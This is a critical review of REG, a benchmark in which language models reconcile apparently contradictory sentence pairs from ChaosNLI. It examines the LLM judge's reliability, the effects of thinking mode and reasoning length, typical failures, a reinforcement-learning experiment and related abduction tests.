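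Small models sometimes try this. In another pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Qwen3.5-2B repeated the hypothesis and added that low costs made the price affordable. The judge marked the answer effective but not coherent.

A restatement with a qualification is harder to detect. Qwen3.5-9B explained the statements about the clay pots by writing that the group relied on one pot at first and eventually got more to meet its growing needs. The judge also passed this explanation, although the first pot did not cook all the food if the later pots cooked any.

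The success rate is the share of pairs for which the explanation passes both checks. It can't be calculated from the other two scores. A model that scores 60% on effectiveness and 80% on coherence could have a success rate anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how many explanations fail both checks.

### Pairs that divide readers

The pairs come from ChaosNLI, an NLI collection introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020). Nie et al. started mainly from pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed, and paid 100 new people to label each one. About 40% of applicants failed a screening test of five easy pairs, and hidden checks later removed others whose accuracy was too low.

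Chan and colleagues used the 1,599 pairs whose premises come from real English texts, such as letters, fiction and transcribed conversations. They kept the 275 for which "contradiction" was the most common label. Gemma 4 31B, acting as judge, labeled 195 of these contradictory, and only those stayed in the test set. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge kept 206, so the set of test items depends on the judge.

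On average, 38 of every 100 annotators did not see a contradiction in these pairs. An annotator who chooses "neutral" accepts that the hypothesis might be true when the premise is, and may have had a particular scenario or reading in mind. REG asks the model to write that scenario down. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) supports this use of annotator disagreement, arguing that researchers should treat it as a sign of coexisting interpretations rather than noise.

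Some ChaosNLI pairs fit this account well. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) sorted the likely reasons for disagreement on 450 of them into ten categories. In one pair, the premise mentions a monument that Jahangir's wife built for her father, who served as Mughal prime minister. The hypothesis is that Jahangir held that office. Thirty-one annotators saw a contradiction, presumably because they assumed there was only one prime minister, and 45 chose neutral. Both statements can be true if the two men served at different times, which is the kind of explanation REG calls for.

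Other disagreements between annotators do not involve a reading that reconciles the two statements. In Jiang and de Marneffe's sample, annotators most often disagreed about inferences that are likely but not certain. Two readers can imagine the same situation and differ only on whether it is improbable enough to rule the hypothesis out. A few pairs consist of questions, which are neither true nor false, yet forty annotators found a contradiction between "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?"

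Some labels are mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 ChaosNLI pairs and explained each choice. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. The annotators had given 878 labels, counting each label once per pair. For 129 of these (15%), no one who had chosen the label still supported it.

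The newspaper pair was among those 500. Only one of the four annotators had called it a contradiction, and that annotator later withdrew the label. Two others chose neutral because the premise gives the lowest price but not the highest. They seem to be right, and if so, the two statements never conflicted. But two of the other annotators accepted the withdrawn explanation as reasonable, so the case is not entirely clear.

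Disagreement among annotators makes it likely that many of the 275 pairs can be reconciled, but does not guarantee that any particular pair can be. In the earlier version of their study, Chan and colleagues found that models succeeded somewhat less often on pairs that more annotators had called contradictory. The correlation was only −0.23, so a pair's share of "contradiction" labels only weakly predicts how hard it is to reconcile.

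### Can the judge tell a good explanation from a bad one?

Every REG score depends on three NLI judgments by Gemma 4 31B. The judge matched the annotators' most common label on 75.05% of all 1,599 ChaosNLI pairs, and on 94.46% of the pairs where at least 80 of the 100 annotators had chosen the same label. Those high-agreement pairs are easier than the ones REG uses, which people disagree about.

Even 75% accuracy is less bad than it looks, because the most common label can change when different people label the same pairs. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people label 200 pairs of the same kind, and their most common label matched the first group's for only 86% of the pairs. We can hardly expect a judge to do better than that. However, NLI accuracy measures how well the judge labels the original pairs, while in REG it must label pairs with a new sentence added, often one written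 to persuade.

Chan and colleagues therefore tested how the judging handled bad explanations. In the earlier version, they shuffled each model's explanations so that every pair of statements received one written for a different pair. The nine judges accepted fewer than 2% of these on average. A harder test used explanations that borrow words from both statements without resolving the conflict. In one example, the premise was that many Americans during the Cold War suspected Communists of infiltrating Washington, and the hypothesis was that Communists assisted the American government. The explanation, written by hand, was that "they" were eager to assist the government by reporting suspected Communists. This sounds relevant, but "they" are the worried Americans, so it doesn't explain how Communists assisted the government. In the latest revision, the judge accepted between 2% and 6% of such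 explanations.

These trials show that the judge doesn't pass every explanation that is on topic, but they don't show how it handles a genuine attempt that nearly works. To check this, Chan and colleagues had two annotators assess 104 model-written explanations by answering questions that corresponded to coherence and effectiveness. The annotators agreed with each other on 76% of the explanations, while the judge agreed with one annotator on 77% and with the other on 72%.

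Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most explanations fail. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.43 between the two humans, and 0.39 and 0.37 between the judge and each of them. Chan and colleagues fairly conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but that is a low standard. Two people with a kappa of 0.43 often disagree about what counts as a successful explanation, so the verdicts of a judge that matches them are uncertain too.

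### What a precision of 0.571 means

The two annotators gave the same verdict on 79 of the 104 explanations. Chan and colleagues treated these shared verdicts as correct and reported that the judge had a precision of 0.571 and a recall of 0.706. Here, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that the humans shared, and recall is the share of the humans' approvals that the judge shared. Only one set of counts fits the published figures:

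| | Humans: success | Humans: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 12 | 9 |
| Judge: failure | 5 | 53 |

The judge was right on 65 of the 79, or 82%. A judge that rejected everything would have been right on 62, so the overall accuracy is not very informative. The judge also accepted 9 of the 62 failures, about 15%, a far higher rate than in the trials with deliberately bad explanations. It evidently makes this mistake more often when the explanation is an honest attempt that nearly succeeds.

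The judge's precision depends on how many of the explanations it grades are good. Only 17 of the 79 were good, so even a modest rate of accepting bad explanations meant that 43% of the judge's approvals were wrong. That percentage would be lower for a model that writes mostly good explanations, because the same judge would have few bad ones to accept by mistake.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a standard correction that takes this into account. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the same as recall, and its specificity, the share of failures it correctly rejects:

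true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

From the counts above, sensitivity is 12/17, or 0.706, and specificity is 53/62, or 0.855. If the judge gives a model a success rate of 20%, the corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.855 − 1) / 0.561, or about 10%. The table shows the corrected rates for judged rates of 20% and 60%, with 95% ranges for a test of 195 pairs, calculated using the formula that Lee and colleagues recommend.

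| Reported success | Corrected estimate | 95% range | Approved explanations that are real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0–28% | 35% |
| 60% | 81% | 55–100% | 95% |

The judge's errors thus raise scores when the true rate is below about 33% and lower them when it is above. If these error rates hold for every model, REG understates the difference between weak and strong models. The ranges are very wide because sensitivity was estimated from only 17 good explanations. They are enough to distinguish a model that scores 20% from one that scores 60%, but not to rank models a few points apart.

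The error rates may well not be the same for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having the same judge, Gemma 4 31B, mark exam answers from two other models. He measured the judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The REG counts give 0.56. On mathematics, the judge scored 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's. On biology, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. When a judge's quality varies that much between models, correcting both models' results with the same error rates can rank the worse model higher. Marking exam answers is different from judging explanations, so the REG judge may be more consistent across models, but Chan and colleagues' 79 agreed verdicts are too few to check this for each model.

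In the second run, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge. It was stricter than Gemma about coherence for all 13 models and usually more generous about effectiveness, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. Only two of the 26 success rates (one for each model with thinking mode on and one with it off) fell outside the 95% ranges from the first run. Chan and colleagues also found no sign that Gemma favoured its own explanations, since Sol scored them slightly higher than Gemma did. The results are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one judge, but they don't show that either judge agrees with people, because two language models can make the same mistakes.

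The judge's nine disputed approvals may not all be errors, either. The human annotators' questions also covered plausibility, which the judge's two conditions leave out. The judge could therefore be right to approve a far-fetched explanation that a human was right to reject, in which case the judge's precision partly measures the difference in criteria.

### What the definition demands and what it leaves out

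REG requires more than reconciling two statements. Reconciliation only has to show that both could be true, but an effective explanation must make the hypothesis *likely*. Suppose a model wrote that clay pots of that period often cracked within months. This removes most of the conflict, because it explains how a group with one pot might have gone through several. But the group may have stayed in the cave for only a few weeks, so a careful judge would answer "neutral" and the explanation would fail.

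If "neutral" were enough, a model could pass with a vague explanation, for instance that the group's habits changed over the years. The stricter condition is meant to prevent this, but it also rewards explanations that assert the hypothesis in qualified form, as both successful answers about the pots did. The judge's instructions may make the test stricter still. Chan and colleagues ask the judge whether the hypothesis is "a valid inference", which a model could read as requiring something closer to proof than their own definition of entailment does.

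The conditions also treat the two statements differently. The premise is fixed, and the explanation must lead from it to the hypothesis. Someone faced with two conflicting reports usually has no reason to treat either one as the premise, and an explanation that works in one direction may be only "neutral" in the other. For example, if the group used several pots and replaced them as they wore out, it does not follow that they had only one at a time.

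Neither check measures whether an explanation is plausible or true. A model could write that a bear smashed the pot every winter and the group made a new one each spring. This explanation should pass both checks, as the worn-out pot does, because it means the group used several pots and it doesn't contradict the premise, though few people would find it as believable.

General knowledge limits which explanations pass, but only through the coherence check. In the earlier version of the study, one premise was that Annette had told the speaker about an escape, and the hypothesis was that the dog had told him. One model's whole explanation was "Annette is a dog." Five of the seven judges that scored it found it incoherent, apparently because dogs don't talk. The judges reject an explanation that is absurd given the premise, but they have no way to prefer a likely explanation over an unlikely one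 that fits.

Chan and colleagues respond to the complaint about plausibility by distinguishing two stages of abduction, which is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. A reasoner first proposes candidate explanations, then weighs them against each other and the evidence. REG tests only the first stage, where unlikely explanations still count. The examples of the invented Cassie and the people in the cave also provide no further evidence to weigh.

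The reply justifies leaving truth out of the score, but it also limits what a high score shows. A chatbot that tells a user why two news reports differ has to complete both stages, and a model that is good only at the first will give confident explanations that happen to be false. REG is also a limited test of the first stage, since it asks for only one explanation per pair. A scientist or a detective needs several competing explanations, and Chan and colleagues list diversity, novelty and factual grounding among the qualities future versions should measure.

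The material is also narrow, since all the pairs are in English and most statements are only a sentence or two long. In a long document, the model might first have to find the conflict, and the surrounding text would rule out many explanations that are accepted here. The selection also favours conflicts that some readers had already found a way to reconcile. Success on these pairs is therefore weak evidence about conflicts that nobody can readily explain, where a new explanation would be most useful.

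Chan and colleagues report no human baseline. People labelled the pairs and assessed some of the explanations, but the only explanations they wrote for the study were the deliberately bad ones. It is therefore unknown how many of the 195 pairs an ordinary reader could reconcile in one sentence, or how many of those sentences the judge would accept. By the judge's count, the best models succeed on about 60% of the pairs, which could be well below or well above what people would achieve. Some of the remaining pairs may have no good reconciliation.

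## How well models reconcile, and how they fail

GPT-5.6 Sol in thinking mode reconciled 62.56% of the 195 REG pairs, the highest rate among the 13 models that Chan and colleagues tested. The lowest was 11.28%, for Qwen3.5-0.8B without thinking. The table shows scores for eight of the models, first without thinking and then with it.

| Model | Coherence, % | Effectiveness, % | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
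| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 72.3 → 72.8 | 26.7 → 22.1 | 11.3 → 16.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 66.2 → 66.2 | 38.5 → 57.9 | 18.5 → 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.4 → 74.4 | 17.9 → 57.4 | 13.3 → 40.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.9 → 80.5 | 61.5 → 70.8 | 44.1 → 54.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 90.8 → 85.1 | 18.5 → 38.5 | 13.3 → 31.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.5 → 81.0 | 57.4 → 62.1 | 45.6 → 47.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.5 → 89.2 | 49.2 → 70.3 | 35.4 → 62.1 |
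| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.6 → 80.0 | 73.3 → 79.5 | 62.1 → 62.6 |

All 13 models scored lower on effectiveness than on coherence, both with and without thinking, although the difference for Sol with thinking was only half a point. Coherence is the easier condition to meet, because a sentence that explains nothing seldom contradicts anything. The judge rated at least 99% of the deliberately useless explanations as coherent. Without thinking, Gemma 4 E4B had the highest coherence but one of the lowest success rates.

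The three scores together separate a model's failures by type. With thinking off, Gemma 4 E4B failed on 169 pairs, and for 151 of them its explanation was coherent but ineffective. With thinking on, Sol failed on 73 pairs. Its explanation was coherent but ineffective for 34, effective but incoherent for 33, and neither coherent nor effective for 6. An explanation that supports the hypothesis by contradicting the premise amounts to arbitration. The judge found this in nearly half of Sol's failures and in 10 of Gemma 4 E4B's 169.

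With only 195 pairs, the 95% range around a success rate extends up to about 7 points either way. The three GPT-5.6 models all scored between 61% and 63% in thinking mode, which is too close to rank them. With Sol as judge, success ranged from 10.19% to 61.65%, and the lowest- and highest-scoring models were the same as in the first run. Only two scores fell outside the first run's 95% ranges, both in thinking mode. Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 51.28% to 41.75%, and Luna from 62.05% to 55.34%. Chan and colleagues ran the GPT-5.6 models at medium reasoning effort, and higher settings might give different results.

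### Thinking mode and the length of thinking

Thinking mode raised the success rate of all 13 models, whichever judge did the scoring. The gain was about 27 points for Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Luna, but only 1.5 points for Gemma 4 31B and half a point for Sol, or one more pair out of 195. Thinking mostly helped with effectiveness, which rose for 12 models, while coherence fell for eight. Sol gave 12 more effective explanations and 11 fewer coherent ones, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

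*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that, on simple math problems, thinking mode helps most in models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The results on REG fit that pattern only loosely. Sol and Gemma 4 31B gained little, which is consistent with it, but the smallest model gained only 5 points.

Among the explanations written in thinking mode, the ones that took longer to produce were less likely to succeed. Every model used more tokens on average for its failures than for its successes. The averages were 1,586 and 1,043 tokens for Gemma 4 31B, but only 122 and 118 for Sol. (The Qwen models averaged between about 4,900 and 6,500 tokens, all to produce one sentence.)

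One possible reason is that some pairs are simply harder, so that models think about them for longer and still fail more often. To allow for this, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors relate to a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form, it is

log-odds of success = *a*(model) + *b* × log₂(output tokens) + *c* × (share of annotators who chose "contradiction")

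The first term gives each model its own baseline. Without it, the result would partly reflect that the GPT-5.6 models write little and succeed often. The last term is a proxy for the difficulty of the pair. Because length enters as a base-2 logarithm, *b* measures the effect of doubling the length.

Doubling an explanation's length was associated with 44.3% lower odds of success (95% range 32% to 55%). If an explanation had a 50% chance of success, one twice as long from the same model, for a pair with the same contradiction share, would have about a 36% chance. A contradiction share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 12.6% lower odds of success.

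The findings that thinking helps and that longer thinking goes with failure are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The first compares the same model with thinking on and off, and the second compares explanations that all involved thinking. Similarly, a medicine can help patients on average even if those who take it longest are the least likely to recover, because the sickest patients need the longest treatment.

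### Does longer thinking cause failure?

The regression isn't enough to answer this, because the contradiction share measures difficulty only roughly. A pair that many readers call contradictory may be easy for a particular model, and a pair that most readers find easy may contain a word that confuses it. Any difficulty that the annotators' labels miss could both lengthen the thinking and lower the success rate.

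Failure to find a good explanation may also make a model's output longer, because a model that finds one quickly can stop, while one that hasn't keeps trying. Longer outputs could therefore fail more often even if the extra length doesn't cause the failures.

A better comparison would have one model explain the same pair many times. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) made this kind of comparison with mathematics problems. On average, choosing the answer with the shortest reasoning instead of a random one raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model, and choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. Differences between questions can't explain that result. Still, an attempt may have become long because of an early mistake.

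To rule that out, experimenters have to set the length of the model's thinking themselves, because asking the model for a certain length isn't enough. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", uses a design that would suit REG. It cuts thinking off at fixed limits from 64 to 2,048 tokens and, in other runs, forces the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped. The model, items and sampling settings stay the same. Because a cut can interrupt a thought, the study also compares uncut attempts of different lengths at the same item.

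Experiments of this kind suggest that too much thinking can reduce accuracy, at least on other tasks. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), making a model think for longer first raised its accuracy from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then lowered it to 70.3% at 15,980. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in several other studies. A regression with a single slope for length can't detect a turning point like this, so REG success might also rise with length at first.

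The length at which more reasoning starts to lower accuracy depends on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts it at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions a model solves only some of the time. Accuracy on those questions was highest close to, or just below, the average length of the model's correct answers. Length made little difference on questions the model nearly always or almost never solved.

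The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the model. In one test in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, especially when the prompt contained several distractions, while OpenAI's o-series models stayed close to perfect at every length. Chan and colleagues' regression estimates a single effect of length for all 13 models, so it could hide similar differences between them.

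The closest comparison is *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 27 collections of problems that require abduction and measured the length of their reasoning in steps. On short problems, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it used two steps and 53.1% when it used eight. As in REG, this is only an association, and Salimi and colleagues point out that models may simply reason longer on harder problems.

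AbductionBench's results on open-ended explanation, however, differ from REG's. Asking a model to write out its reasoning often made its explanations worse. Luna's score on a task about mechanisms in materials science, for example, fell from 76.7% to 64.7%. The scoring may account for some of the difference. AbductionBench's judge compares each explanation with a single reference answer, so it can reject a good explanation that differs from that answer, whereas REG accepts any explanation that passes both checks. The prompts also differ, since AbductionBench asks for written reasoning instead of turning on a model's thinking mode.

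### What the failures look like

Chan and colleagues print several explanations with extracts from the reasoning behind them. They chose not to classify explanations formally and didn't count how often each kind of failure occurs, so the examples illustrate the failures without showing which are common.

**Repeating the statements.** Without thinking mode, Qwen3.5-2B answered the newspaper pair by repeating the hypothesis, and didn't explain how an item priced at 5 or 6 cents could cost $5. In thinking mode, its reasoning covered subscriptions, shipping fees and bulk purchases, and it answered that the total reaches $5 when someone buys many copies. The judge accepted this answer. Sol gave much the same explanation without thinking, and added that the bundle would contain roughly 100 preprints.

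**Missing the conflict.** In another pair, the premise is that Ralph Ellison, like Hemingway, equates becoming an artist with becoming a man, and the hypothesis is that the two writers made the comparison in different ways. Gemma 4 E2B, in non-thinking mode, wrote that Ellison's interest in making art was part of a wider human journey, which Hemingway explored in his own stories. The sentence is fluent and mentions both writers, but it doesn't identify any difference in how they make the comparison. Sol, in thinking mode, wrote that Ellison approaches the parallel through racial identity and Hemingway through courage and self-reliance. Whether or not this is good literary criticism, it explains how the writers can share an idea but treat it differently.

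An irrelevant explanation can even support the wrong side. In the cave example, Qwen3.5-9B, with thinking turned off, wrote that the single pot was probably communal and that "individual pots were not used for cooking". If so, the group had even less need of several cooking pots.

**A model can misread a statement early on.** In one premise, an explorer lands at a village in 1493 and names it Sainte-Marie. The hypothesis is that the village is not named *after* the explorer. These hardly conflict, since an explorer can name a village after a saint. But early in its reasoning, Gemma 4 E2B restated the hypothesis as the claim that the explorer did not name the village. It then looked for someone else who could have, and concluded that the local inhabitants chose the name. The judge found this explanation effective but incoherent, because the premise states that the explorer named the village.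 The model had solved a harder problem than the one it was given, and more thinking could not help unless it reread the hypothesis.

Salimi and colleagues found a similar pattern across many reasoning traces. They counted steps whose claims the model later contradicted without acknowledging it. Chains that ended in a wrong answer contained more of these steps from the start, before the model had considered the answer it would eventually give. In one detective puzzle, the culprit was the uncle of a boy named Rusty, but Luna decided in its second sentence that a note in chapter 16 of a stolen book pointed to Rusty himself, and it interpreted the rest of the evidence accordingly.

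**Redrafting a good idea.** In thinking mode, Qwen3.5-2B produced a promising explanation for the newspaper prices about 6% of the way through its output, and Qwen3.5-9B produced one for the clay pots at about 7%. Both then continued for thousands of tokens, rewording the explanation, trying other ideas and repeatedly checking the two statements. Qwen3.5-2B's full output for the newspaper question was 4,984 tokens, compared with 27 for Sol.

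*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes overthinking that is merely wasteful from overthinking that turns a right answer into a wrong one. By the judge's verdicts, both REG examples were merely wasteful, since both final explanations passed. But the overthinking in the clay pots example may have been harmful. Qwen3.5-9B's early idea was that the group started with one pot, broke it and got more, which could mean that they had one pot at a time. Its final answer, that the group acquired *additional* pots as its needs grew, fits the premise less well. If the judge was wrong to pass that answer, the redrafting made the explanation worse and the REG score doesn't reflect it.

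### Training a model to reconcile

Chan and colleagues also tested whether training models to reconcile statements improves other kinds of reasoning. They say that earlier training on abduction in symbolic logic had poor benefits for realistic tasks. They suggest that exercises in ordinary language would carry over better, because realistic problems depend on ambiguity and on what people leave unsaid.

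The evidence for a weakness in symbolic training is fairly thin. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained two models separately on symbolic deduction, induction and abduction. Training on abduction produced the lowest scores on their natural-language tests, but the gap was small. Qwen3-8B's best average was 69.34% after training on abduction and 70.14% after training on deduction, while the Llama model's was 56.79% and 58.70%, respectively.

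For their own experiment, Chan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Qwen3.5-2B, with thinking off, wrote eight explanations for each pair, and Gemma 4 31B judged them. The reward depended on both of the judge's labels:

| Premise and explanation | Together they contradict the hypothesis | Neutral | Together they entail the hypothesis |
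|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation contradicts the premise | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neutral | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Premise entails the explanation | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues reward a coherent explanation only if it is also effective. They chose this rule because models already produce coherent explanations more easily than effective ones, and a model rewarded separately for coherence might learn to write harmless sentences that explain nothing.

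The full reward of 1 is harder to justify. It goes to an explanation that the premise already entails, while one that adds a new fact gets 0.5. Explaining Cassie's coffee purchases by mentioning her coworkers would therefore earn only 0.5, because "Cassie hates coffee" doesn't imply that she has any. If a premise makes an explanation very likely, and the two together make the hypothesis very likely, then the premise alone should make the hypothesis fairly likely. So when the judge considers a pair contradictory, an explanation should earn the full reward only if it changes how the judge reads the premise or if the judge is inconsistent. This scheme may push a model towards rewording the premise instead of supplying the missing facts that reconciliation often needs.

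Chan and colleagues tried three values of a setting that limits how far one training step can raise the probability of an unlikely word. They trained three models at each value and averaged the results on two tests of detective stories:

| Qwen3.5-2B | True Detective, % | MuSR, % |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no thinking | 22.51 | 38.40 |
| Trained, limit 0.20, no thinking | 23.21 | 43.47 |
| Trained, limit 0.28, no thinking | 24.61 | 40.53 |
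| Trained, limit 0.36, no thinking | 23.73 | 43.20 |
| Untrained, thinking | 25.65 | 57.20 |
| Random guessing | about 24 | 50 |

All six averages for the trained models fall between the untrained model's score without thinking and its higher score with thinking. They are all close to or below chance, so they don't show that the models can solve these mysteries.

True Detective, which Del and Fishel (2022) built from a puzzle website, has 191 stories of about 1,200 words each, mostly with four suspects. Visitors to the site solved 47% of them on average. Training raised the model's score by at most 2.1 points, or four puzzles, which brought it roughly to the level of chance. Language models have since done better, with a best result in AbductionBench of 73.3% on a sample of 50 puzzles.

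*MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. The murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity. The other suspect has two of the three, along with a suspicious detail that is irrelevant to the crime. By majority vote, human annotators identified the murderer 94.1% of the time. The trained models' average accuracies were all below the 50% expected from guessing.

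The untrained model's score of 38.40% is too far below 50% to be explained by chance. The irrelevant suspicious detail may have led the model to choose the innocent suspect, or the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. In the second case, training could have raised the score by teaching the model to answer in the right form, without improving its reasoning. Counting the unusable answers before and after training would help to settle this.

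The effect doesn't look reliable across settings either, since the value that gave the best result on True Detective gave the worst on MuSR. The untrained model's scores correspond to exactly 43 of 191 puzzles and 96 of 250 stories, as one would expect from a single run. If that run went badly, all the trained models would look better by comparison.

Even a reliable gain would need a control, because almost any reward can improve some Qwen models. In an experiment reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains mainly to test problems the model had already seen, and finds that only correct rewards helped consistently on new problems. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unresolved. Both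 detective tests are older than Qwen3.5, so that model may have seen them too. A fair version of the REG experiment would therefore train another copy of the model with random rewards and compare the two.

In a larger study, *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four models on a mixture of abductive tasks, rewarding both correct answers and reasoning that used the evidence well. On 11 tasks absent from training, the trained models scored an average of 7.4 points higher than the untrained ones. One of the four, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, gained 30.8 points on the MuSR murder mysteries. But copies rewarded only for correct answers gained most of the same benefit, so the reasoning rewards added an average of 2.7 points. The REG experiment had no such control, so its gain of at most 5.1 points could come from reinforcement learning in general and have little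 to do with reconciliation.

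## Other tests that ask for an explanation of something unexpected

Reconciliation is one form of abduction, and researchers have tested other forms for longer. Results on those tests may help show whether models score poorly on REG because they have trouble explaining things in general or because the statements appear to conflict.

### Explanations that need not resolve a conflict

In αNLI, a test from 2019, a model reads two observations and chooses between two explanations of what happened in between. In one item, someone writes that their wife had Martin Luther King Day off, and then that the couple spent a relaxing evening on the couch. The expected explanation is that they spent the day cycling at a lake, and the alternative is that they had no time to do anything. In a companion task, the model sees only the observations and writes its own explanation. Both tasks use a dataset called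 ART.

The two observations fit together, so the model only needs a likely link between them. A conflict may even make the choice in αNLI easier, because the model can treat an apparent contradiction as a reason to discard an explanation. In AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues print the reasoning of Gemma 4 31B on this item. The model dismissed the second explanation because having no time contradicts having a day off. But both could be true if only the wife had the day off and the writer had to work. In REG, a model would have to supply that fact about the writer's job.

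δ-NLI, from 2020, starts with a premise that leaves a hypothesis open, and the task is to add a fact that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. Suppose the premise is that a woman is standing outside a theatre with a suitcase, and the hypothesis is that she is an actress. A poster by the door with her face on it would strengthen the hypothesis. If she was asking passers-by the way to the station, that would weaken it.

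A strengthening fact works much like an effective REG explanation, but it only has to make an open hypothesis more likely, while a REG explanation has to turn a contradiction into an entailment.

Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *UNcommonsense Reasoning*, tested something closer to reconciliation. They collected about 21,000 short situations, each paired with an unlikely outcome, and asked for an explanation that would make the outcome likely. In one, Cameron tries sushi for the first time and really dislikes it, yet the outcome is that Cameron will want to stay and eat more. One explanation is that Cameron keeps eating to avoid disappointing a partner who was excited about sharing the meal. Like the coworkers in the coffee example, the partner is a missing detail that explains how both statements can be true.

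About half of the outcomes were wrong answers from existing tests of common sense, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Zhao and colleagues removed any outcome that more than half of the annotators judged impossible. Many of the remaining outcomes are surprising but not contradictory. For example, a man uses his Kindle all the time and then wants to return it.

Raters compared the explanations two at a time. In the original study, on items about social situations, they preferred the crowdworker's explanation in 30.8% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 32.4%, and called the rest ties. The best explanations were written by a person and then expanded by GPT-4. These beat GPT-4's own explanations by 43.2% to 20.0%, but they were also about three times as long, which may have influenced the raters.

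Preference is a looser standard than REG's. In another item, the power fails during a concert and nobody can see, yet the outcome is people dancing in a well-lit room. GPT-4 explained that someone in the audience had a powerful flashlight. A rater might well prefer this to the crowdworker's answer, which was simply that people found the light switch. But a REG judge could reasonably fail GPT-4's explanation as ineffective, on the grounds that one flashlight does not make a room well lit.

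Newer models do much better. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, repeated the comparison with an LLM judge instead of human raters. GPT-5.4's explanations beat the crowdworkers' 84.0% of the time and the expanded ones 61.5% of the time. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the figures were 56.0% and 33.0%. AbductionBench instead scores models' UNcommonsense explanations against reference answers, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest, at 78.7%.

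### Repairing a theory

All of these scores depend on a person's or a model's opinion of an explanation. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) removed that dependence by putting the problem into formal logic. The model receives a defeasible theory, like the one about Tweety the penguin, and edits it. A program then works out what follows from the edited theory. The theories were built from the Gene Ontology, a database in which biologists record what gene products do.

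In most of the tasks, the model has to supply a missing fact or rule to restore a lost conclusion. The revision tasks are the closest to reconciliation, because an observation contradicts one of the theory's predictions and the model has to write an exception that withdraws that prediction without damaging the rest of the theory.

Let *E*(*T*) be the set of conclusions that a theory *T* supports, *T*′ the theory after the model's edit, and *q* the contradicted prediction. The program accepts a revision if it meets three conditions:

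1. The edit has a permitted form.
2. *q* is not in *E*(*T*′), so the theory no longer makes the wrong prediction.
3. Every other conclusion in *E*(*T*) is also in *E*(*T*′).

Together, the last two conditions mean that the edit removes *q* and nothing else:

*E*(*T*) \ *E*(*T*′) = {*q*}

The experimenters leave the observation out of the theory, because adding the fact that Tweety does not fly would settle the matter without any revision. The model just has to stop the theory from predicting the opposite of the observation, which REG would count as merely "neutral". It does not have to make the theory predict the observation. DeFAb is stricter than REG about what must survive, because a revision has to preserve every conclusion except one, while a REG explanation only has to avoid contradicting the premise.

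Cooper and colleagues illustrate the choice of exception with a small theory in which birds fly by default. The theory has four birds, two of them penguins, and the observation is that one of the penguins does not fly. The table shows how the released rule and a stricter rule that Cooper and colleagues propose treat three possible exceptions.

| Exception | Predictions of flight it withdraws | Released rule | Proposed rule |
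|---|---|---|---|
| This penguin | The observed penguin's | Accept | Reject |
| All penguins | Both penguins' | Reject | Accept |
| All birds | All four birds' | Reject | Reject |

Cooper and colleagues criticise their released rule for accepting an exception that covers only one animal. Worse, in this example the rule rejects the exception a biologist would write, one for all penguins, because the prediction that the second penguin flies counts as a conclusion to preserve.

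Under the proposed rule, each task also contains similar cases to which the exception should extend. The program accepts an edit only if

*E*(*T*) \ *E*(*T*′) = *W*

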